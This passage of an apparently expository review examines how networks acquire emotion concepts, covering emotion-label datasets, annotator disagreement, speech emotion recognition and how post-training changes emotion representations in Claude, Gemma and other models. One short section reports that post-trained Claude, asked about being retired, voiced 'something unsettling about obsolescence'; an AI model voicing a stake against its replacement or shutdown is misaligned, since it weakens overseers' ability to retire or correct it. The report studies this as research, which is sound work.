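CLIP networks, which learn to match images with their captions, did better, at 80.5% to 87%. But OpenAI trained them on its own collection of 400 million captioned images, so their advantage may not come from language. For a fairer comparison, Conwell and colleagues used networks that had the same architecture, in three sizes, and had all learned from the same 15 million images. Some learned only to match altered copies of an image, some only to match images with captions, and some to do both.

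| Change from image-only training | Average gain in variance explained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Captions instead of altered copies | 1.0 points | −2.7 to 4.1 |
| Both captions and altered copies | 6.7 points | 3.7 to 9.6 |

Replacing the visual objective with a language-based one made no clear difference, but combining the two produced a modest improvement. The captions also added data, so the improvement isn't purely an effect of the objective.

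Captions preserved much less of the information. When GPT-2 processed only a program's caption of each image, GPT-2's representations explained 38.6% of the explainable variance, compared with 19.4% for word counts from the same captions. The best combination of captioning program and language model explained about 60%, compared with 83% for a CLIP network that used the images. Better captions might narrow the gap further.

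These results are about beauty, which isn't the same as valence, since a photograph of a snowy graveyard may be both beautiful and sad. A linear regression can also predict ratings from cues that tend to go with beauty, such as open landscapes, so its success doesn't show that the network has a single concept of beauty.

### Did the objective discover emotion?

None of these networks used emotion labels in their original training, but what they learned about emotion depended on the choice of training data as well as the objective. People write reviews to give their opinions, so a sentence like *I'm very happy with it and would buy it again* is almost a sentiment label. Radford and colleagues chose reviews because they wanted a network that represented sentiment, and they thought it was unrealistic to expect one trained on books to learn the exact sentiment of a review.

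Finding the unit also required labels, but most of the relevant knowledge must have come from the network's training on unlabeled reviews, not from the probe's training on labels. A positive or negative label carries at most one bit of information, so the 232 labels needed to match the previous best system carried at most 29 bytes. That is far too little to specify how people express approval and disappointment in English.

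However, the labels determined which concept the researchers found. None of the network's 4,096 units is marked as the sentiment unit, and a probe trained on a different property might have picked out different units. Even k-means depended on human judgment, because Tigges and colleagues had chosen adjectives that differed mainly in sentiment. Similarly, Hugentobler, Haase and colleagues (*Child's play*, 2026) estimated the valence of words for children from their similarity to a list of label words, and had to investigate how the choice of list affected the results.

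Representing sentiment helped the network predict the next byte, but only because the reviews contained so much sentiment, and human choices helped to identify that representation. To measure how much the training objective contributed, researchers would have to train the same network on the same reviews with a different objective.

Sentiment is also narrower than emotion. Someone might write in a film review, *I cried for the whole last hour and can't recommend it enough.* A unit that tracks sentiment should treat this as positive, but that wouldn't show whether the network has learned anything about sadness.

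## What emotion labels teach

A network can pick up sentiment from unlabeled reviews, but a developer who wants it to tell grief from disappointment usually trains it on examples that people have labeled. What the network learns depends on who the labelers were, which emotions they could choose from, how much they knew about the situation in each example, and what the developer did when the labelers disagreed.

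### How people label comments, faces and voices

For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had 82 annotators label 58,009 Reddit comments. The annotators were all native English speakers from India. They chose from 27 emotions or "neutral", with a definition and examples for each emotion, and could pick more than one. They had to identify the emotion the writer expressed, but they saw only the comment, not its author or the forum it came from.

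Three annotators labeled each comment, and two more did so if no two of the first three had chosen the same label. To prepare the training data, the researchers dropped every label that only one annotator had chosen, which left 93% of the comments with at least one label. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski quotes the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One annotator chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, another admiration, another gratitude, and the last approval and desire. Under this rule, only approval would remain, although three of the five annotators didn't choose it.

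Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two annotators agree than they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In GoEmotions, agreement between annotators ranges from 0.75 for gratitude to 0.10 for grief, with fear at 0.39 and anger at 0.31. The average over the 27 emotions is 0.29. Even this average is partly due to how the researchers chose the emotions. After pilot rounds, they removed boredom, calmness, doubt, indifference and "heartbroken", which annotators rarely chose or had trouble agreeing on. A network trained on these labels therefore can't classify a comment as bored, even when its author was.

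Annotators agreed most about emotions with an obvious vocabulary, such as *thanks* for gratitude and *lol* for amusement. The classifier that Demszky and colleagues built from BERT did best on the same emotions. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of its "fear" labels that were right) and recall (the share of fearful comments it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

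The F1 score was 0.86 for gratitude, 0.60 for fear, 0.47 for anger and 0 for grief. Grief was also rare, with about a thirtieth as many examples as admiration, so we can't tell how much of its score of 0 came from scarcity and how much from disagreement.

AffectNet, a dataset of faces that Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor released in 2017, is much larger, but most of its hand-labeled images have a label from only one annotator each. The researchers collected about a million images by entering emotion-related phrases into search engines, and twelve annotators labeled roughly 450,000 of them. Two annotators labeled the same 36,000 images and agreed on 60.7% of them. Nobody knows which of the remaining labels a second annotator would have disputed. The search phrases may also have favored posed faces, since people who caption a picture "sad face" have often made the face on purpose.

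Speech researchers settle disagreement between annotators in different ways. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller, 2025) describes two datasets. For FAU-AIBO, a set of recordings of German children, five experts marked individual words for 11 emotional or communicative states. Researchers then used rules to turn these marks into two or five classes for longer stretches of speech. For MSP-Podcast, annotators chose emotion categories and rated arousal, valence and dominance from 1 to 7. The dataset gives the average of the ratings. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained their category classifiers only on recordings with an agreed category, which left out the recordings that people found most ambiguous.

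### Mistakes and real disagreement

Surge AI, a company that sells data labeling, asked its own workers whether the labels of 1,000 random GoEmotions comments were reasonably accurate, and they found strong errors in 308 (The Next Web, July 2022). The company had a commercial interest in the result, but accepting a reasonable label is a more lenient test than independently choosing the same one, so 31% is still a lot. One of its examples was a cheer, "LETS FUCKING GOOOOO", with a negative label. Demszky and colleagues list the same swear word among the strongest markers of anger and annoyance in their data. A network trained on these labels would probably learn that association and misclassify similar cheers.

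Some of the disagreement comes from the format of the labels. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) compared human labels with labels from GPT-4, a language model, on 500 texts from each of three datasets, excluding texts that GPT-4 refused to process. The labels differed for 438 of the remaining 486 GoEmotions comments, but for only 124 of 483 passages from ISEAR, in which people describe emotional events from their own lives. An exact match is much harder in GoEmotions because a comment can have any combination of 28 labels, whereas each ISEAR passage has one of seven. The study also oversampled rare emotions in GoEmotions.

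Annotators can also reasonably give the same text different labels when its context is missing. *Emo Pillars* (2025) cites an analysis showing that more labels fit a GoEmotions comment without its context. *Context Unlocks Emotions* (2023) proposes using large language models to audit emotion datasets.

### Three annotators against two

Suppose five people label the message *Fine. Do what you like.* Three choose anger and two choose sadness. (The example is invented.) A majority vote turns this into the single label "anger", and the loss is −ln p(anger), as for next-word prediction. A developer can instead train on the full distribution:

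loss = −0.6 × ln p(anger) − 0.4 × ln p(sadness)

| Network's probability of anger | Loss with majority label | Loss with full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

If three of five people call a message angry and the network is trained on the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of anger rises towards 100%. If it is trained on the full distribution of labels, the loss is lowest when that probability is 60%. The majority vote also gives this message the same label as one that all five people called angry, so the network can't learn from these labels that the second message is clearer.

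The effect is less extreme over a large dataset. If 60% of all potential annotators would call such messages angry, the probability that five random annotators produce a majority for anger is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

About a third of these messages would therefore have the label "sadness". A network that saw many of them without memorizing each one would settle near 68%. It would overstate how much people agree but still learn that they disagree.

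In *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016), Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on faces. They had ten people relabel each image in FER2013, a set of about 35,000 small grayscale photographs. The same architecture predicted the majority label with 83.9% accuracy when trained on majority labels and 84.7% when trained on the full distribution of labels. The gain is small, but this accuracy doesn't measure how well a network predicts which faces people disagree about.

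Even the full distribution of labels doesn't show why annotators split three to two. The writer might be both angry and sad, or two of the annotators might read every short reply as sad. Researchers need each annotator's labels to distinguish these cases, and the GoEmotions release includes them.

### Whether a face shows what someone feels

All of this assumes there is a right answer for annotators to find. Paul Ekman's theory of basic emotions gives one reason to think there is one. It holds that a small number of emotions, such as fear and anger, evolved to deal with recurring problems, and that each has a characteristic facial expression. In 1971, Ekman and Wallace Friesen reported that Fore people in New Guinea, who had had little contact with outsiders, could match photographs of faces to short emotional stories far more often than chance would predict, although they tended to confuse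 fear with surprise. If the theory is right, an annotator who labels a face "fear" is detecting an emotion with fairly definite boundaries.

In Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain makes each instance of emotion by using learned concepts to interpret sensations from the body in a particular situation. On this view, anger is a category of varied cases that share no single facial movement, so annotators who label a face angry are applying their own concept of anger to it.

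Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence on faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They asked how often people in a given emotional state make the expected face, and how often people who make that face are in that state. They found that people do scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time, and that people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. A calculation shows why both questions matter. Suppose people scowl 30% of the time when angry and 5% of the time otherwise, and are angry 10% of the time. (Only the 30% comes from the review.) The share of scowls that indicate anger is

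0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.4

So a system that labels every scowl "angry" would be wrong 60% of the time, and it would also miss 70% of the anger.

The review also criticized the method behind much of the evidence for universal expressions, which has people choose from a short list of emotion words. People agree more about a face when they choose from a list than when they describe it freely. Most labeled datasets also use such a list, so their agreement figures may be inflated too.

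Defenders of basic emotions reply that people learn to hide what they feel, and that emotions provoked in a laboratory may be too weak to produce a full expression. Both points are plausible, but they make the theory hard to test unless it also predicts when an expression will appear. Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner reply instead that the link between emotion and expression looks weak because researchers use too few categories. Demszky and colleagues, who include Cowen, cite his work distinguishing 28 emotions in facial expressions and 27 kinds of emotional experience evoked by short videos.

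In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to classify faces in six million videos from 144 countries. They found that expressions tended to occur at similar kinds of events across world regions. This is good evidence that facial expressions vary systematically with circumstances. But the network had learned its categories from annotators, and an event such as a wedding doesn't determine what any one guest feels. The finding is therefore compatible with the review's conclusion that a face alone is weak evidence of feeling.

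### What a classifier can learn from observers

A classifier can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Suppose annotators confuse fear and surprise at random in 30% of cases. The most common label for each kind of face is still correct, so a network that learns to predict that label would always be right. But a network will also learn errors that follow a pattern, such as calling every polite smile happy, and a test labeled by the same annotators will count those errors as correct.

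A network trained on observers' labels can therefore learn how people like those annotators would label a case, given the same list of labels and the same amount of context. The labels carry some information about feelings, because observers are often right. But to learn to recognize the feelings that observers miss, like those of the smiling waiter who is secretly furious, the network would need other evidence, such as people's own reports.

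*Do LLMs Feel?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to get closer to what speakers feel. In its example, a girl is apprehensive but speaks optimistically to encourage a friend. To get more training examples, the team had a language model write conversations with an emotion label for each line. Two researchers then labeled the lines without seeing the original labels, and the team kept a line only if both researchers' labels matched the model's. This produced 14,009 lines, but the filter removes any line whose emotion either researcher failed to detect. The speakers are also fictional, so there is no self-report to check the labels against.

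### Hearing valence in a voice

Speech is useful for testing what labels contribute because researchers can train networks on the same rated recordings with and without pretraining on unlabeled speech. For years, speech emotion systems predicted arousal much better than valence. *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos et al., 2022) investigated why pretrained transformers had narrowed this gap.

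They used seven wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT networks. In pretraining, these networks learn to fill in hidden stretches of a recording, without transcripts or emotion labels. The researchers then trained them to predict listeners' average ratings for 62 hours of recordings from MSP-Podcast. The table shows the results on new speakers for the best overall network, the same architecture without pretraining, and CNN14, an older design that also started from random weights. The score is the concordance correlation, which is 1 only when predictions match the ratings in level and spread as well as in order.

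| | Arousal | Dominance | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN14, no pretraining | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Pretraining made a modest difference for arousal and a very large one for valence. Switching to a transformer without pretraining made all three scores worse. *Representation learning through cross-modal conditional teacher-student training for speech emotion recognition* (2021) had earlier found a similar pattern among pretrained networks. The valence score was 0.36 with the smaller wav2vec 2.0 network and 0.55 with the larger HuBERT network, while arousal rose only from 0.73 to 0.75.

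The improvement came largely from the words being spoken. Wagner and colleagues took transcripts of about half the test recordings and had a speech synthesizer read them, which removed the speaker's emotional intonation. The best network, a transformer, still scored 0.43 for valence on the synthetic speech, while CNN14 scored about zero. The transformer had therefore learned to recognize pleasant and unpleasant language from sound, without being given transcripts.

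The network became sensitive to the emotional meaning of words only when training on the ratings could change its pretrained layers. When the researchers kept those layers fixed and trained only the output layers, the valence score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on real speech and to 0.02 on synthetic speech. Both the unlabeled speech and the labels were necessary, as in the earlier worked example, where most of the gain appeared only when two ingredients improved together.

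Other comparisons in the paper suggest that the kind of pretraining also matters. A network pretrained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages scored 0.36 for valence on these English recordings, compared with 0.64 for one pretrained on 60,000 hours of English. The smaller wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT networks have the same architecture and learned from the same 960 hours of speech, but differ in how they learn to fill in the hidden speech. HuBERT scored 0.53 and wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.48. This comparison mostly isolates the effect of the training objective, but each result comes from a single training run.

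### How acoustic cues vary between datasets

If words convey much of the valence, a classifier trained on speech whose words are uninformative should learn something different. *From Speech to Editable Concepts* (Zhang and Hain, 2026) tested this on three collections of recordings. In CREMA-D, actors say the same twelve neutral sentences in six emotions, so only the voice differs. IEMOCAP contains scripted and improvised conversations, and MELD contains television dialogue.

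They used separate programs to turn each recording into a written description. It gave the transcript, five levels for properties such as pitch, volume and speech rate, and the speaker's estimated age and gender. A language model had to name the emotion from this description alone. The researchers tested three models before and after training them on the emotion labels. These are the results for Qwen2.5, as F1 averaged over emotions and multiplied by 100:

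| | Transcript only | Voice properties only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, before | 4.3 | 27.9 | 5.9 |
| CREMA-D, after | 11.7 | 43.0 | 44.2 |
| IEMOCAP, before | 46.1 | 36.5 | 51.7 |
| IEMOCAP, after | 69.9 | 45.5 | 74.4 |
| MELD, before | 36.2 | 13.8 | 33.8 |
| MELD, after | 37.2 | 13.5 | 37.0 |

Before training on emotion labels, the model relied so heavily on words that adding CREMA-D's neutral transcripts kept it from using the voice well, and it labeled most recordings neutral. Training corrected this, so labels can change which evidence a model relies on even when they don't teach it to use a new kind of evidence.

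Next, the researchers deleted one voice property at a time from the descriptions given to a trained model. On CREMA-D, this lowered Qwen2.5's score by 2.5 to 6.3 points, with the largest drop for speech rate. Deleting speech rate changed 48% of "neutral" answers across the three models to "disgust", all of them for fast speech. The actors tended to perform disgust slowly, and 29% of disgusted recordings were in the slowest of the five levels, compared with 6.5% of neutral ones. On IEMOCAP, volume mattered most, because sad speakers were often quiet. On MELD, no deletion changed the score by more than 0.3 points, although deleting volume still changed 7% of "happy" answers to "neutral".

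The models therefore learned to associate the label "disgust" with a convention of one group of actors, and we shouldn't expect slow speech to identify disgust elsewhere. All three models showed broadly the same dependence, which suggests that it comes from the data. But one of the models is built on another, and a different kind of classifier might have used different cues. The descriptions also leave out a lot of the information in the voice. Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the three models, scored 78.7 when it learned directly from the CREMA-D audio, compared with 45.6 from its best written descriptions.

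### Label quantity, label quality and choice of classifier

Wagner and colleagues also measured the effect of label quantity by training a shortened version of their best network on different shares of the 62 hours. They tested it on podcasts, IEMOCAP and MOSI, a set of video film reviews rated for sentiment.

| Share of labeled recordings | Arousal, podcasts | Valence, podcasts | Valence, IEMOCAP | Sentiment, MOSI |
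|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

For arousal, a quarter of the labels worked nearly as well as all of them. For valence, more labels kept helping on podcasts and film reviews, perhaps because they covered more vocabulary, but made little difference on IEMOCAP. With pretraining, about three hours of labeled speech gave a valence score of 0.24. That was twice the score of the full-length transformer trained without pretraining on all 62 hours, about twenty times as much labeled speech.

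Demszky and colleagues tested whether GoEmotions labels help with other text datasets. They trained BERT on GoEmotions and then on a new dataset, and compared this with training on the new dataset alone. Training on GoEmotions first clearly helped when they used only 100 or 200 labels from the new dataset. With 80% of the new dataset, the difference mostly disappeared in the three cases they discuss in detail. Labels from another dataset can therefore substitute for missing ones, but they add little when a developer already has plenty of suitable labels.

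Improving label quality has had small effects on measured accuracy. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) used language models to find and replace unreasonable labels. The F1 score on GoEmotions was 0.652 with the original labels and 0.653 with the replacements, but 0.642 when only the training labels were replaced. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) revised suspicious training labels in three datasets and tested on the original labels. Results improved slightly on GoEmotions, worsened on BRIGHTER and were mixed on XED.

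These results don't show that label errors are harmless. If the test labels contain the same mistakes as the old training labels, the test penalizes a network for no longer making them. A fair test would need carefully checked labels and, for felt emotion, self-reports. The language model's corrections may also be wrong.

A better classifier raises scores on GoEmotions. In 2020, an LSTM reached an average F1 of 0.41 and BERT reached 0.46. In 2025, *Emo Pillars* reached 0.55. Neither gain shows the effect of architecture alone, because BERT had the advantage of pretraining and *Emo Pillars* also trained its models on emotion examples before using GoEmotions.

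Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared 43 networks on recognizing emotion in speech and found almost no relationship between performance on the MSP-Podcast dataset and a network's age (a rank correlation of 0.05) or size (0.03). This evidence is weaker than it seems because they trained all the networks with the same settings, and ten did no better than guessing, including some of the pretrained types that had done well in Wagner and colleagues' study. Tuning the settings raised one large HuBERT network's score, the average share of each emotion that it recognizes, from 0.57 to 0.62. Networks that ranked higher on MSP-Podcast also tended to rank higher on two other datasets without further training, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.84.

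On FAU-AIBO, the winners of a 2009 competition scored 0.703 at separating negative from other speech, where guessing gives 0.5. The best of the newer networks scored only 0.717, even though the researchers chose its settings using the test results. Classifiers may have little more to learn from these labels, which combine five experts' marks using a set of rules. The short recordings may also contain too little information for a much higher score, and the study can't determine which explanation is right.

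## What post-training changes

Post-training can affect how a model handles emotion even when nobody labels emotions. For example, if developers prefer calm or cheerful replies, training may change what the model represents as well as what it writes. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version should help show where emotion concepts come from, but the two models differ in several aspects of their training at once.

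### Imitating replies and choosing between them

Supervised fine-tuning, such as instruction tuning, keeps the pretraining objective, while preference training changes it. A common method of preference training, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses two replies to the same prompt. For each reply, the program calculates how much the logarithm of its probability has risen since this training began:

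margin = β × (rise for preferred reply − rise for rejected reply)

loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin))

The developer chooses the constant β. Suppose a user has turned down a model's answer three times, and the preferred next reply is calm while the rejected one is despairing. At the start of training, both rises in log-probability are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the calm reply and halves that of the despairing one, the rises are 0.69 and −0.69. With β = 0.5, the margin is 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.41. In supervised fine-tuning on the calm reply, the loss would depend directly only on that reply's probability.

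Reinforcement learning is further from text prediction, because there is no correct next word to compare the model's output with.

An assistant therefore differs from its base model in training text, objective and number of weight updates. Testing the model after each stage would help separate these effects, but few developers release a copy from every stage. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that OLMo, a family of open models, is an exception. Even with a copy from every stage, a new stage usually changes both the data and the objective. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares four stages of OLMo-2-7B and notes that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one objective.

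### Claude before and after post-training

Anthropic probed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base model with the same emotion vectors. The prompts included neutral questions and emotionally difficult messages, such as one from a user who had stopped talking to most people because only the AI seemed to listen. The researchers measured how active each vector was at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply.

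Post-training left the model's emotional profile recognizable but changed it a good deal. The base model's readings correlated with the assistant's at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones, which means they account for about 69% and 45% of the variance in the assistant's readings.

The change was similar for both kinds of prompt (r = 0.90), though somewhat larger for the difficult ones. Post-training raised the activation of vectors such as "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy", and lowered "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". When asked about Anthropic retiring the model, the base model replied that it would accept the decision. The assistant's reply included the phrase "something unsettling about obsolescence".

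The base model's reply also described its author as an AI assistant made by Anthropic. Its pretraining text probably included writing by or about such assistants, so pretraining and post-training may be less separate than their names suggest.

When the researchers repeated their test of preferences between activities, the two models gave mostly similar results, but the assistant consistently showed a weaker preference for activities that were unsafe or contrary to the developers' aims.

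All of this assumes each vector means the same thing in both models, because the researchers didn't derive new vectors from the base model. They argue the results fit this assumption. But if post-training had rotated the fear direction, the old vector could show less fear in a passage the model still represented as frightening.

The assumption also affects how we interpret the correlation of 0.90. In our two-dimensional example, adding (1, 0) to every representation would raise every fear score by 0.6, even for calm passages. A fixed change like this at the colon would produce the same shift in scores for every prompt, even if the change had nothing to do with emotion.

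### Six Gemma models

Hollowell avoided this problem by deriving separate vectors for each model. The six models were the base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 with about 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. All six processed the same 205,200 stories, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote following Anthropic's design. The table uses emotion vectors from a layer two-thirds of the way through each network, and shows how closely the first two components of each model's 171 vectors matched human ratings.

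| Model | Variation on first component | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 9B base | 29.9% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Every model has a strong valence axis and a weaker, more variable arousal axis. Before collecting the data, Hollowell registered predictions and a minimum size for each effect, which was 0.15 for a change in correlation. On average, tuning raised the valence correlation by 0.056 and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.083, although Hollowell predicted that both would rise. All the other registered measures at this layer also changed by less than their minimums. One measure of stability across layers changed by more than its minimum, but only because of the final layer of the base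 27B model.

A change below the minimum could still be real. The minimum for correlations assumes that the base and tuned results are independent, but both use ratings of the same 45 emotions. Hollowell estimates that this makes the minimum six to fifteen times stricter than necessary. An unplanned analysis that allowed for the overlap found that the small changes in valence and arousal were consistently in one direction. The study is therefore good evidence against a large reorganization of emotion concepts, but not against a small one.

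The arousal results also depend on the choice of layer. Tuning lowered the 2B model's arousal correlation by 0.14, but reading the base version one layer later raised it by 0.16.

Hollowell also compared the similarities between every pair of emotions in the base and tuned models. The two models agreed at above 0.99, on a scale where 1 means identical. "Regretful" was among the five emotions that moved furthest at every model size, and "guilty" was among the top six. Both are moral emotions about oneself, but a test found no clear evidence that tuning mainly affects such emotions. The test included only seven of them and could have missed a large effect.

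Part of the valence axis exists before the network's layers do any processing. A model first looks up a list of numbers for each token in its embedding table. Hollowell averaged these lists over each story and derived emotion vectors from the averages, much as Barenholtz did with static word vectors. Valence correlations were 0.48 to 0.51 across the six models, while arousal correlations were 0.12 to 0.18 and not statistically significant. The layers therefore add to both axes, but arousal depends on them much more. For the 2B and 9B models, valence appeared only after Hollowell removed the directions that varied most in neutral text.

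Google trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation from a larger model, and the 27B model from scratch. Some of the emotion structure in the smaller base models may therefore come from distillation rather than text prediction, and comparisons between sizes also mix size with training method. Distillation can't explain the base 27B model's valence correlation of 0.72. But all six models share a tokenizer and come from one family, so other families might respond differently to tuning.

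Hollowell also ran a test similar to Anthropic's, applying each tuned model's vectors to both the base and tuned versions on 500 neutral dialogues. The readings correlated above 0.99, but much of this agreement came from each model's average representation. After Hollowell subtracted the averages, the correlations were 0.83 at 2B, −0.12 at 9B and 0.95 at 27B. Base and tuned readings can therefore correlate highly overall even when they differ a lot on individual texts.

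In the 27B model, tuning lowered "nostalgic", "guilty" and "reflective", and raised "resigned", "docile" and "nervous". By contrast, Anthropic found that post-training raised "reflective" in Claude. Overall, the changes in Gemma were at most weakly related to those in Claude, and the 27B model's changes had little in common with those in the smaller Gemma models. The studies used different prompts and measured different positions, but their results show no sign that post-training generally pushes models toward the same moods.

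### Other base and tuned pairs

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2. They derived emotion directions from neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, then checked whether eight collections of human writing produced similar directions. For English, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.84 in base Llama to 0.93 in tuned Llama, and from 0.88 to 0.90 in OLMo.

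The effects of tuning look less favorable when judged by the distances between emotions. When the researchers compared the human writing with the rewritten sentences, they found these distances greatly distorted in about half of tuned OLMo's layers. An emotion can therefore have a similar direction in both kinds of text but different distances from other emotions. After tuning, probe accuracy fell from 47% to 40% for English in Llama but rose from 42% to 47% in OLMo.

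Other probe results also suggest that post-training did not create the basic emotion categories. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes on about 400,000 genuine, rewritten and synthetic Reddit comments. A language model had labeled each comment as one of six emotions or "neutral", so random guessing would be about 14% accurate. The probes were already 69% to 76% accurate on seven base models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families.

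Zhang and Zhong conclude that fine-tuning sharpens emotion representations, but their results only partly support this. When the input was just the comment, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 points in Qwen and lowered it by 1.8 to 4.1 points in Llama. Fine-tuned models did better than base models in every case only when the researchers put the comment in a chat format, and that comparison changes the input as well as the model.

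The effect of post-training also depends on whether the model is reading or writing. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found little change from tuning when models read text. When they wrote text, the vectors for different emotions were much better separated in tuned Llama 3.2 3B than in its base version, slightly better separated in tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and no better separated in tuned Mistral 7B.

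### Training away expressions of distress

How a model represents distress is a separate question from how readily it writes distressed replies. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) tested how readily nine models write such replies by giving them tasks such as number puzzles with no solution and repeatedly rejecting their answers. Another language model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10, with 5 or above counted as high. In conversations with eight attempts, over 70% of runs with the 27B version of Gemma 3 showed high frustration, compared with below 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

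To test whether Gemma's frustrated replies came from post-training, the researchers needed a method that would also work on base models. They cut 20 of these replies short and had Claude paraphrase the openings. Base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo then continued the paraphrased openings.

The base models showed broadly similar levels of frustration, especially on puzzles. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. When given openings that were still calm, tuned Gemma produced highly frustrated text 6% of the time, compared with 2% for base Gemma and 0% for tuned Qwen and OLMo. The difference between families therefore seems to come mostly from post-training. Soligo and colleagues didn't have access to the details of Gemma's post-training, so they couldn't tell which data or objective was responsible.

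The researchers then tried to reduce the frustration with more training. To obtain calm replies, they added reassurance to the prompts, kept only the calmest results, and removed the reassurance before training. DPO on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to puzzles reduced the average rate of high frustration from 35% to 0.3%. Frustration also fell on opinion questions and ordinary requests, although the training pairs contained only puzzles.

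Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm replies didn't reduce the frustration, and one version slightly increased it. One possible reason is that supervised fine-tuning, unlike DPO, doesn't directly penalize frustrated replies. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because only the DPO data included frustrated replies, and the two runs also used different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data.

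DPO didn't seem to remove knowledge of emotion. The model's score on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, didn't get worse. When the researchers gave the model part of an extremely frustrated reply to continue, 38% of its continuations were highly frustrated, about the same as for base Gemma. DPO made the model much less likely to start writing this way, but the model could still continue a frustrated reply.

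DPO also reduced the emotion measured in the model's central layers, even when the versions from before and after training processed the same frustrated replies. Training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training every layer, while training only from layer 40 onward didn't work well. So DPO changed how strongly the model represented emotion as well as its final choice of words, and its effects don't fit a simple division between learning a concept and expressing it.

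### Does pretraining supply the concepts?

As a fairly good approximation, pretraining supplies emotion concepts and post-training governs when the model uses them. Base models already have a valence axis and representations of many emotions. Post-training has small effects on how these are arranged but can have large effects on which emotions are active and what the model writes.

Studies of other concepts have found a similar gap between what models represent and how they answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a human or an AI had written German texts. Probes distinguished the two well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Probes on every model were also nearly perfect at detecting whether negated statements were true. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers.

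In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled examples from news texts to the fine-tuning data. This improved the model's answers about newspaper and textbook passages but made it tend to answer wrongly about chat messages. The probes on the texts themselves changed little. A small amount of post-training data can therefore strongly affect how a model uses information it already represents.

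However, Laubrock also found cases where post-training changed the representation. In the four models where the study traced the improvement on negated statements, the earlier layers' representation of the statement itself contributed to it, strongly in one model. We should expect post-training to change the representation of emotion in some cases too.

Even if the claim is right, it applies only to pretraining as a whole, because these comparisons don't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the objective of predicting it.

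If probes could read an emotion in the post-trained model but not in the base model, using the same varied passages for both, that could be evidence against the claim. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports a somewhat similar change for a different property. In OLMo-2-7B, a probe's accuracy at reading a state described in the prompt rose from 79% to 95% after supervised fine-tuning, then leveled off. This doesn't show that fine-tuning created the representation, because the base model might have held the same information in a form the probe couldn't read.

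The emotion studies mostly use emotions with common English names, which appear throughout pretraining text. A concept specific to an assistant's situation would be a harder test, and Anthropic couldn't rule out that its methods missed representations of such concepts in Claude.

A developer could test the claim more directly by removing most emotional writing from the pretraining text, retraining the model, and then applying ordinary post-training. If the resulting assistant recognized and used emotions as well as one trained on the full text, pretraining on emotional text wouldn't be necessary.

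Researchers could also steer base and post-trained models with each other's vectors. If a base model's "guilty" vector made the base model write about guilt but didn't do so in the post-trained model at any strength or layer they tried, post-training would probably have changed how the model represents guilt as well as when it uses the concept. "Guilty" and "regretful" would be good emotions to test first because they moved so far in all three Gemma pairs.

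## How the content of the training data shapes a concept

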